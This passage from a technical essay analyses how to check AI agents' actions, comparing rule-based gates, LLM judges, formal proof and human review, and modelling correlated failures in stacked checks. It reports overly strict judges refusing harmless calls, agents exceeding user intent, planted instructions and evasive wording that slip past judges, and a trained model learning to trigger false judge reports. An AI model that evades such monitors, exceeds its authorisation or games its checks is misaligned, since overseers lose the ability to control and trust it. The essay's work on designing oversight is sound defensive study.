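A judge is a bad choice for checking sums and dates. In *VerAct*, Nguyen ran 28,080 episodes with four language models to compare ways of enforcing safety constraints, such as medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisite steps. Having models verify the actions lowered performance by 41%, which Nguyen attributes to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). A symbolic checker, which applies explicit logical rules, let no violations through and reached 80.1% success, compared with 15.4% for guardrails that relied on generated code. Explicit rules are best suited to thresholds and prerequisites, so the result supports using gates for such constraints,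 but it has little bearing on whether a judge can match two descriptions.

Even so, developers give judges work that a gate could do. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that matched nine supplier invoices with recorded expenses. A critic model found that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers from one supplier, issue dates from another and totals from a third, and it sent the work back until they were included. This was useful, but a gate that rejects empty fields would have caught all of these omissions.

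Judges do better on questions of intent. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* describes a Layered Governance Architecture, in which a judge decides whether each risky tool call is consistent with the user's task. On a benchmark of 1,081 calls, five judges stopped between 93.0% and 98.5% of the calls that resulted from planted instructions or poisoned documents, while simpler language classifiers stopped less than 10%. The judges did worse on malicious plug-ins, which do what they promise but also do something harmful. The judges also refused between 3.2% and 37.7% of harmless calls. These figures are only a rough guide, because the models were small or are now old, and one of them had generated the test cases.

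Suppose that 100 calls in 10,000 are attacks. A judge that stops 93% of attacks and wrongly refuses 3.2% of harmless calls will stop 93 attacks and about 317 harmless calls, so more than three-quarters of its refusals are false alarms. The invoice company would have this problem because most invoices are genuine. A clerk who keeps finding nothing wrong will soon stop looking closely.

More capable models have reduced this problem considerably. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. Fixed rules first let through actions such as reading a file, and the judge handles the rest in two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff, the two passes together refused 0.4% of harmless actions.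 They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but accepted a vague instruction as consent. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much worse results for the judges in three widely used products, which approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. The main problem was that the judges' instructions lacked the relevant rules. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files. Stronger models did not consistently help. When the researchers added the missing rule and resubmitted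 the same actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the judges refused fewer legitimate actions. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so these results show what judges achieve with an ideal contract.

A judge at the invoice company has the same problem if the question is "Is this payment all right?", because it must guess the company's policy. It has a definite rule to apply if the question is whether two lines describe the same service and includes the rule that travel costs need a separate order.

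Judges can also be far too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge reported policy violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. It caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its reports were correct. The researchers also trained a model to provoke violations, using judges to score it. During training, reported cases of changing data without confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a gate for the same rule confirmed none of them. The model had apparently learned to trigger false reports from the judge.

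The text under review can sway a judge, a weakness that gates mostly lack. Wording designed to evade the judges in the Layered Governance Architecture got past them much more often than ordinary attacks did. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own explanations and its tool outputs before the judge sees a case, and reports that including them made the judge worse at catching overstepping. But Yang and colleagues found that once the rule was explicit, adding tool outputs cut misses from 9% to 2%, and adding facts such as a file's owner cut them to 1%. The best compromise is probably to let an ordinary program fetch the few facts that matter and to keep free text out. Some danger remains, because a dishonest supplier can write "already matched, approve" in the description of an invoice line, and the judge has to read that line to do its job.

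Gates and judges have different weaknesses. A gate gives repeatable answers based on a rule anyone can read, but it cannot assess meaning. A judge can handle wording that nobody foresaw, but nobody can predict its errors by reading a rule. Using both can help when a gate only approximates the real condition. In Yang's test, the 174 rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both.

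### Formal proof

A test covers only the cases that somebody ran, while a formal proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, because it derives a property from the program or its rules by logic alone. Formal proof is better suited to the ordinary programs around a language model than to the model itself. Nobody can prove that the model will read every invoice correctly, since there is no exact definition of a correct reading.

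Hegelich and colleagues prove that an agent in their design can pass on a narrower permission than it holds, but never a wider one. If the coordinator permits payments of up to €10,000, no chain of delegation can raise that limit. *NOMOS* verifies its translated rules statically (without running them) before they control any action.

At the invoice company, a proof could rule out a fault that lets a payment skip the coordinator when the batch is exactly full, a case testers might never think to try. Like the proofs that accompany single actions, it would not catch a misread total or a forged invoice, and it holds only for the version of the program it covers. Proof is therefore most worthwhile for a small program that rarely changes and that every other check depends on, such as the controller that enforces the verdicts.

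### Human review

People can find out things that no system has on record. If an invoice shows a new bank account, an employee can phone the supplier on a number the company already had and ask whether the change is genuine. The call would expose a forgery that passes every gate in the worker's contract.

People are much less reliable when they have to approve a long series of routine actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One permission prompt in each session was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

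Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. An accountant responsible for a company's money would presumably be more careful. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the decline over a session is a warning to anyone who plans to have a clerk approve hundreds of payments a day.

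The form of the question seems to matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and 3% of single permission requests. Plans may just contain more to object to, but they also give a reader something to think about. A clerk would probably approve three fraudulent payments mixed in with 300 identical prompts, but would have a fair chance of spotting a fraud if shown just those three, each with the old bank account number, the new number and the source of the change.

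Only the person who asked for the work can recognise some errors. In 522 sessions with Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system, users rejected 7.9% of the results after the automated critics had finished. The reasons included ambiguous requests and matters of taste. The researchers could not measure how often the critics had sent back correct work.

### A procedure for choosing

The designer now has to sort the statements in each contract by the kind of check they need, and should not leave this to a language model. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined 73 criteria for a credit agent and found that every model tended to claim that a program could check criteria that need judgement. Only 24 of the criteria needed judgement, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper recommends finding out by execution, which here means writing the gate and trying it on past invoices.

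1. Write down the rule behind the statement. If nobody can, the finance department must settle it before any checker can apply it.
2. If a program can decide the statement from the artefact, use a gate.
3. If the answer lies outside the artefact, have a program fetch it from the system of record or run the work in a test copy, and then apply a gate to the result.
4. If something still depends on meaning, give a judge that part alone, with the rule and the necessary facts. Its approval must never override a gate's rejection, and doubtful cases go to a person.
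5. If a fault in one small, stable program would defeat all the other checks, consider proving that program correct.
6. Before an action that nobody can undo, ask a person, and attach the evidence.

Taken literally, the last rule would send every bank transfer to a person and bring back the long series of prompts that people handle badly. It is better for a person to approve the day's batch as a single plan and individually examine only large payments and those to new or changed accounts.

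The procedure also determines how to make the missing delivery check. For goods, a gate can compare the invoice with the warehouse receipt. A service such as "Advisory work, March" has no such receipt, so the manager who ordered it has to confirm that the company received it.

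## Calculating how much reliability a stack of checks adds

Suppose the invoice company's agents draft 1,000 payments, of which 50 are wrong. Two checks examine every draft, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. The first check lets 5 wrong drafts through. How many of those 5 also get past the second check depends on whether the two checks tend to miss the same drafts.

If the misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 5, so on average 0.5 wrong payments go out. If the second check always gives the same verdict as the first, all 5 go out. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, 1.85 go out, nearly four times the number for independent misses. Each check has the same 10% miss rate in all three cases, so the company couldn't tell which case it was in by testing the checks one at a time.

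### The formula for two checks

A check gets a score of 1 for each wrong draft it misses and 0 for each one it catches. Its average score is its miss rate, p. The product of two checks' scores is 1 only if both miss the draft, so the average product is the joint miss rate, the share of wrong drafts that get past both.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so the covariance here is ρp(1−p). Therefore:

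joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1−p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037, or 1.85 of 50 drafts. Dividing this rate by p gives the second check's miss rate on drafts that got past the first, which is 37% rather than 10%.

Correlation matters more as the checks get better. If two checks each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.01% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 0.31%, about 31 times as high.

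*SAGE* (2026), a framework for safeguards on generative AI, gives the version for unequal miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two checks have miss rates of 5% and 20%, both miss 1% of errors when they are independent and 3.6% when their correlation ρ is 0.3. The combined miss rate can never exceed 5%, because an error that gets past both checks must get past the better one. A company that knows nothing about ρ can therefore count only on the reliability of its best single check.

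Published arguments for stacking safeguards often assume that the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example with safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If ten such techniques fail independently and harm occurs only when all of them fail at once, the chance of harm is 0.0000000001. If the ten always failed together, it would still be 10%. A correlation of 0.3 between failures is plausible for language models, since Yang found two judges that each missed 10.5% of harmful actions and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

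### The Odds Law

With more than two checks, the calculation is easier using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The company's drafts start at 950 right to 50 wrong, or 19 to 1. If the checks are independent and never refuse a right draft, each one multiplies the odds by ten. The first leaves 950 right and 5 wrong, or 190 to 1, and the second raises the odds to 1,900 to 1.

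Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general rule. If a check accepts a share β of right artefacts and a share α of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted artefact is right are the old odds multiplied by β/α. This ratio is the check's likelihood ratio, Λ. If k equally good checks must all accept, and their errors are independent once it is settled whether the artefact is right, then:

odds after k checks = starting odds × Λᵏ

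Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after k checks = starting log-odds + k ln Λ

The log-odds of correctness therefore rise by the same amount, ln Λ, with every check.

In Aksu's example, a model is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so Λ, the ratio of those two rates, is 4. The share of right answers among those accepted rises from 55% to 83.0% after one check, 95.1% after two, 98.7% after three and 99.92% after five. A majority vote among fresh answers from the same model would need about 1,400 answers to reach 99.92%. If a check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, Λ is 1 and the check does not improve reliability.

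The 99.92% applies only to answers that pass every check. Five checks that each accept 80% of right answers together accept 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the stack rejects two-thirds of the right answers. On average, the model has to produce five or six answers to get one that passes. At the invoice company, this would leave most suppliers waiting.

The law is simple algebra and holds whenever the checks are independent. But each additional check must be independent of the others, and the checks in a real stack are often similar.

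### Why later checks catch less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) changes one assumption of the Odds Law, that a check is equally likely to miss every error. Instead, each wrong artefact has its own chance of being missed, which is low for an obvious error and high for a subtle one.

Suppose that 45 of the company's 50 wrong drafts are easy to catch, with a 5% chance of being missed at each check, and the other 5 are hard, with a 55% chance. The average is still 10%. On average, the first check lets through 2.25 easy errors and 2.75 hard ones. Because most of these are hard, the second check misses about a third of the errors that reach it. By the third check, almost all the remaining errors are hard, and it misses about half.

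| Checks | Wrong drafts left if every draft has a 10% miss chance | Wrong drafts left if miss chances are 5% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

The two columns agree after one check and differ by a factor of about 500 after five. As Han notes, correlation doesn't reduce the benefit of the first check, but it does undermine extrapolating from that check to the rest of the stack. The checks don't influence each other here, and their misses are correlated only because some drafts are harder than others for every check.

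*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces the idea to work by Eckhardt and Lee that predates language models. They studied separately written versions of the same software and showed that the versions tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. The same reasoning applies to an agent and a single check on its work. If smudged invoices are harder both to read and to check, the reading agent's errors will be harder to catch than errors planted at random, so a miss rate measured on planted errors will be too low.

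#### The moments formula

To calculate the odds after k checks, Han takes each wrong artefact's miss chance, α, raises it to the power k, and averages the result over all wrong artefacts. An artefact with miss chance α gets past k checks with probability αᵏ, so this average is the share of wrong artefacts that get past all of them. Statisticians call it the kth moment of α, written mₖ. If the checks never refuse right artefacts:

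log-odds after k checks = starting log-odds − ln mₖ

If every artefact has the same miss chance, mₖ is αᵏ and the formula reduces to the Odds Law. If the chances vary at all, each check adds less to the log-odds than the one before. The variance of the miss chances is ρp(1−p), and the second moment, m₂, is p² plus that variance, so the formula for two checks is a special case. In the example with easy and hard drafts, ρ is 0.25.

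Han usually describes the spread of miss chances with a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average miss rate is a/(a+b) and the correlation is 1/(a+b+1). For an average of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.7 and b is about 1.63. The first check then misses 30% of the errors that reach it, the second 51%, the fifth 74% and the tenth 86%. If half the artefacts are right at the start, the results are:

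| Checks | Right among accepted, under independence | Right among accepted, in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five checks, the true failure rate is 4.7%, about 20 times the predicted rate. With ten, it is 1.8%, about 3,000 times the predicted rate.

Correlation also changes how the failure rate falls as checks are added. Under independence, it falls exponentially, so in this example each extra check eventually divides it by 3.3. In Han's model it falls as a power law, roughly in proportion to 1/kᵇ. With b at 1.63, doubling the number of checks divides the failure rate by about three, so going from ten checks to twenty helps about as much as adding one more independent check would. How many checks are worth running is a separate calculation, but correlation clearly changes the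 answer.

These figures come from a model, not from working checkers. Han tested the method on synthetic data, with 4,000 generated cases in each experiment. After fitting the model to eight verdicts per case, Han predicted 95.4% reliability at five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the method can recover a pattern known to be in the data, but not that real checkers follow a beta distribution or have a correlation of 0.3. A company can estimate the correlation between its own checkers from logs of repeated verdicts.

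The model also assumes that all the checks have similar weaknesses. It suits a judge that answers the same question ten times, or ten judges that tend to miss the same errors. A gate that adds up invoice lines and a judge that compares descriptions have different hard cases, so each artefact would need a separate miss chance for each kind of check. Han acknowledges this and recommends adding different kinds of check instead of more of the same kind.

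### The ceiling set by a blind spot

Under the power law, the failure rate still falls towards zero, but slowly. If some errors form a blind spot, with a miss chance of exactly 1, the failure rate stops falling well above zero.

Let s be the share of wrong artefacts in the blind spot. As the number of checks grows, mₖ falls towards s and never goes below it. If p₀ is the share of artefacts that are right at the start, the highest reliability that any number of these checks can reach is:

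maximum reliability = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)s)

Suppose 5 of the company's 50 wrong drafts pay for goods that never arrived, and every check compares only the invoice with the purchase order. Then s is 0.1, and the ceiling is 950 right drafts out of 955, or 99.5%. The stack can multiply the odds by at most 1/s, which is ten. One good check of this kind nearly reaches that limit by itself, so the second adds very little and the tenth almost nothing. A query to the warehouse can raise the ceiling because it brings in new information. Aksu proves a more general version: no series of checks that all use the same evidence can be more reliable than the best possible single decision based on that evidence.

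*SAGE* derives a similar limit by assuming that, with probability γ, a common fault disables all the checks at once, and that otherwise their misses are independent. The joint miss rate is then at most γ + (1−γ) times the product of the separate miss rates. With a γ of 1% and two checks that each miss 10%, the bound is about 2%. With ten such checks, it is still just over 1%. If the company needs a joint miss rate below 1%, it has to reduce γ, because improving the individual checks won't be enough.

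It isn't clear how large blind spots are in practice. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had small models solve school maths problems and a second model judge each solution without the answer key. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The researchers suggest that stronger models make subtler errors.

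These shares, which Rajput and colleagues call the blind spot, are miss rates for a single check. A second attempt might catch some of the errors, so the shares only put an upper limit on s. The models are also old. The direction is still worrying, because if a company upgrades the agent doing the work but keeps the old checker, the checker may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge cut the share of wrong solutions accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones.

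### When more checks make the result worse

So far, Han's checks have refused only wrong artefacts. Real checks also refuse correct ones, and are more likely to refuse some than others. For example, a judge may keep objecting to a genuine invoice because the supplier describes its work in an unusual way.

The number of right artefacts that get through then shrinks too, so the result depends on which group shrinks faster. Han's example starts with equal numbers of right and wrong artefacts. On average, a check accepts 67% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so a single check clearly helps.

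| Checks | Right among accepted, under independence | Right among accepted, in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at 78.7% with five checks, then falls to 62.3% with twenty. Of 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong artefacts, about 181 right and 49 wrong pass five checks, and about 10 right and 6 wrong pass twenty. By then, the checks nearly always accept the remaining wrong artefacts but still have a fair chance of refusing most of the remaining right ones, so each further check removes a larger share of the right artefacts than of the wrong ones.

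More checks eventually do harm if right artefacts that almost always pass are scarcer than wrong artefacts that almost always pass, whatever the average pass rates are. The designer can use a beta distribution to calculate where reliability peaks, which in this example is at about the fifth check.

The numbers are deliberately unfavourable. A check that rejects a third of correct artefacts is a poor one. A gate that adds up invoice lines rejects almost none, so a stack of good gates is unlikely to perform this badly. The result shows the risk of stacking strict judges that must all agree.

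### Trying again after a rejection

If a system redoes rejected work, and the new attempts come from the same mix of right and wrong work and face the same twenty checks, the accepted work will still contain about 10 right artefacts for every 6 wrong ones. Retrying makes the system more likely to produce an answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Han is therefore too generous in suggesting that false rejections matter less when the system can retry, because a wrongly refused artefact then needs only another attempt.

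Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* sets out a condition under which repeated checking with regeneration can still return the right answer. In this method, one model produces an output and n checkers vote on it. If at least k approve, the system returns the output. Otherwise, it discards the output and generates a new one.

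Each possible output has its own approval rate. Suppose the checkers approve the best right draft 90% of the time and the most convincing wrong draft 60% of the time. If a draft needs approval from 75% of the checkers, then with many checkers the right draft will almost always pass and the wrong one almost never will. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the company spends more, if the output with the highest approval rate is a safe one. If the most convincing wrong draft has a higher approval rate than every right draft, adding checkers favours the wrong draft.

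The method was tested on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the second, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret. Without checks, 62% of the final maths answers were wrong, and 22% of the bot's replies revealed something about the password. With six checkers, these rates fell to 15.6% and 3.2%. On the maths problem, each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

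Watts and Sokol predicted these rates in two ways. One estimate used only the average approval rates of good and bad responses, much as the Odds Law does. The other gave each sampled response its own approval rate, as Han does with errors.

| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checks | 62% | 22% |
| Measured with six checkers | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Predicted from average approval rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
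| Predicted from separate approval rates | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate, from average rates | 50 times | 41 times |
| Cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate, from separate rates | 109 times | 160 times |

With six checkers, the two estimates are close to each other and to the measured rates. They differ much more at very low failure rates, as Han's theory would also predict. Neither trillion-to-one estimate is very trustworthy, because they rest on samples of 100 and 50 responses. A bad response that appears once in 1,000 attempts would probably be missing from both samples, and if the checkers nearly always approved it, it could limit the reliability of the whole system. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous.

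This is another reason for the invoice company to name the failed condition in every rejection, as the worker's contract does. If the reader just keeps extracting the total until a judge accepts it, the judge may eventually accept a wrong total.

### When every layer must hold

The calculations so far apply to redundant checks, any one of which can stop the error, but many layers each check for a different error. If the worker makes sure the amount is right, the coordinator makes sure the bank account is right and a third check rules out duplicates, a payment is right only if all three succeed. Even a perfect check on the amount can't prevent a payment to the wrong account.

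Bensalem and colleagues give bounds for this case. Suppose 97% of payments have the right amount, 98% go to the right account and 99% are not duplicates. Then out of 1,000 payments, 30 have the wrong amount, 20 go to the wrong account and 10 are duplicates.

- If no payment has more than one fault, 60 are wrong and 940 are right. This is the worst case, and the general formula for three layers is the sum of the success rates minus 2: 0.97 + 0.98 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.94.
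- If the faults are independent, a few payments have more than one, and the share that is right is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.941.
- If the faults overlap as much as possible, all of them fall on the same 30 payments, and 970 are right. Reliability can't exceed 0.97, the success rate of the weakest layer, a limit that Aksu also proves.

Assuming independence therefore overestimates the reliability of redundant checks, because correlation makes all the checks miss the same errors more often. It underestimates the reliability of layers that must all hold, because correlation concentrates the faults in fewer payments.

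Correlation also has a smaller effect here. In the example at the start, the number of wrong payments that got past two redundant checks rose from 0.5 to 5 as the correlation rose from 0 to 1. Here, moving from the worst case to independence changes the result by only a tenth of a percentage point, because faults are rare and seldom coincide by chance. A company that knows only each layer's success rate can therefore use the worst-case figure with little loss of accuracy.

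With records of complete runs, multiplying the first layer's success rate by the second layer's rate among runs where the first succeeded, and so on through the stack, gives the exact overall success rate. In Bensalem and colleagues' care robot example, the layers have success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the overall rate is 0.77 in the worst case and 0.787 if the layers fail independently. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the later layers' rates might rise to 0.94 and 0.96, and the overall rate to 0.857. These numbers are illustrative, and they stress that only measurement can show whether the earlier layer helps the later ones.

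Strength in one layer doesn't make up for weakness in another. If the robot's middle layer falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the worst case falls to 0.62. Improving both of the other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

### An estimate for the invoice company

A real stack contains both arrangements, so the company should calculate each kind of error separately. It multiplies the number of errors of each kind by the joint miss rate of the checks that could catch them, then adds up the results.

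Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong drafts have the wrong amount, 15 have the wrong account and 5 are duplicates, and each check misses 10% of the errors it looks for. The worker and the coordinator both check the amount, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. The coordinator and the executor both compare the account with the same supplier register, so they make the same mistakes. Only the coordinator looks for duplicates.

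| Error | Wrong drafts | Joint miss rate | Wrong payments sent | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 30 | 3.7% | 1.11 | 0.30 |
| Account | 15 | 10% | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Duplicate | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 50 | | 3.11 | 0.95 |

The company would send about three wrong payments per 1,000 drafts, whereas the estimate that assumes independence gives fewer than one. Wrong accounts cause the most failures, even though they are half as common as wrong amounts and two layers check for them. A third check against the same register would leave wrong-account payments at 1.50 per 1,000 drafts. An independent check that also missed 10%, such as a phone call to the supplier, would cut them to 0.15.

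## Shared assumptions: why separate checks miss the same error

The estimate for the invoice company used a correlation of 0.3 between the worker's misses and the coordinator's, with no explanation of why two separate checks would miss the same drafts. Software engineers ran into this problem long before AI agents, when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by writing several versions of each.

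### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The computer runs every version and takes the majority's output. A related design uses two versions and reacts when they disagree. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two for signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement turned the lights red. Both designs work best if the versions fail independently, which many engineers simply assumed.

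Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. An earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in the specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

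Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight failed at once. Students at both universities made the common mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of the two. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds.

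Voting still helped. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen without any copying when some inputs are difficult for everyone, as the hard drafts are in Han's model. Suppose that half of all programmers mishandle each of 1,000 inputs in a million, and nobody mishandles the rest. Each programmer's version then fails on about 500 inputs, and any two versions fail together on about 250. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be only 0.25.

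The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and tested too little. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had not produced the same result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. The average version in one UCLA experiment failed on 27% of inputs, compared with 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult.

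Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from NASA. A team that included one of their critics, John Kelly, tested 20 versions written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had concluded that this assumption did not hold for their program, so predictions based on it might be far too optimistic. They had never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

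Programs written by coding agents show the same pattern. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents from five vendors. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares this experiment with the original. The agents wrote 69 programs, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. In each language, two or more programs failed together on about 425 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 57 for Python and 6 each for Pascal and Rust. Neither a different vendor nor a different programming language was enough to make the failures independent.

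### How often language models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

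Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a checker still needs to catch the plausible ones. The measure matters most when one layer repeats another's work and compares the results. If the coordinator extracts an invoice total again with a second model, a misread total gets through only when both models misread it in the same way, because a mismatch raises an alarm.

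When two judges that can only accept or reject an artefact are both wrong about it, they give the same verdict, so comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal the error. It is therefore useful to measure how often judges err on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

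On average, the errors of two judges had a correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

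All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. At the invoice company, nine approvals would look like overwhelming evidence for a payment.

Ambiguous sentences, where a judge's "error" may be a reasonable reading, explain only a little of the overlap in errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth just 2.67 votes. On a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time, they were worth 1.99. Stronger models have since replaced the judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect that progress alone makes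 errors more diverse.

#### Failures common to a whole pool

Pairwise correlations alone can't show how many errors will get past a stack of three or more checks. Suppose three checks each miss 100 of 1,000 wrong drafts, and each pair of checks has 10 misses in common. Independence predicts the same overlap for each pair, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the number of drafts that get past all three checks is 10 if every pair shares the same 10 misses, zero if each pair shares a different 10, and one if the checks are fully independent.

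In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general result and counts the shared failures directly. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 330 maths problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while estimates fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The estimate was exact for two models but fell further below the actual rate as more models were added. In programming, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 problems, or 7.9%.

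These counts are small, so the true rate for maths could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Newer models will also solve some of the 17 problems. Chen's explanation, that some problems are beyond every model in the pool, matters more than the exact figure.

Question format affects how often all the models fail together. On a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, all the models missed the same 10 (12.7%) when they had to write their own answers, but there was no question they all missed when they could choose from a list. With a list, at least one model in a large pool is likely to guess right. A judge choosing between "accept" and "reject" can also guess right, so a panel whose judges rarely all err together may owe part of its record to guessing.

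### When a model checks its own answer

When an agent reviews its own work in the same conversation, the reviewer shares nearly everything with the author. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) isolated one part of this problem by planting the same error either in the model's own answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. The model needed the same knowledge to correct the error in both cases.

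The "self-correction blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. This is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's, not the share of its own errors that it misses. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error and 28% of the time when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

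A fresh conversation looks less promising as a fix for natural errors. Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as somebody else's work. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, or the new setting may not have been enough to prompt a correction.

Tsui attributes the gap to training examples that almost never show a model correcting itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. The training data for models that reason at length includes many such corrections, so the gap is probably smaller in current agents.

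### Judges that seem to fail differently

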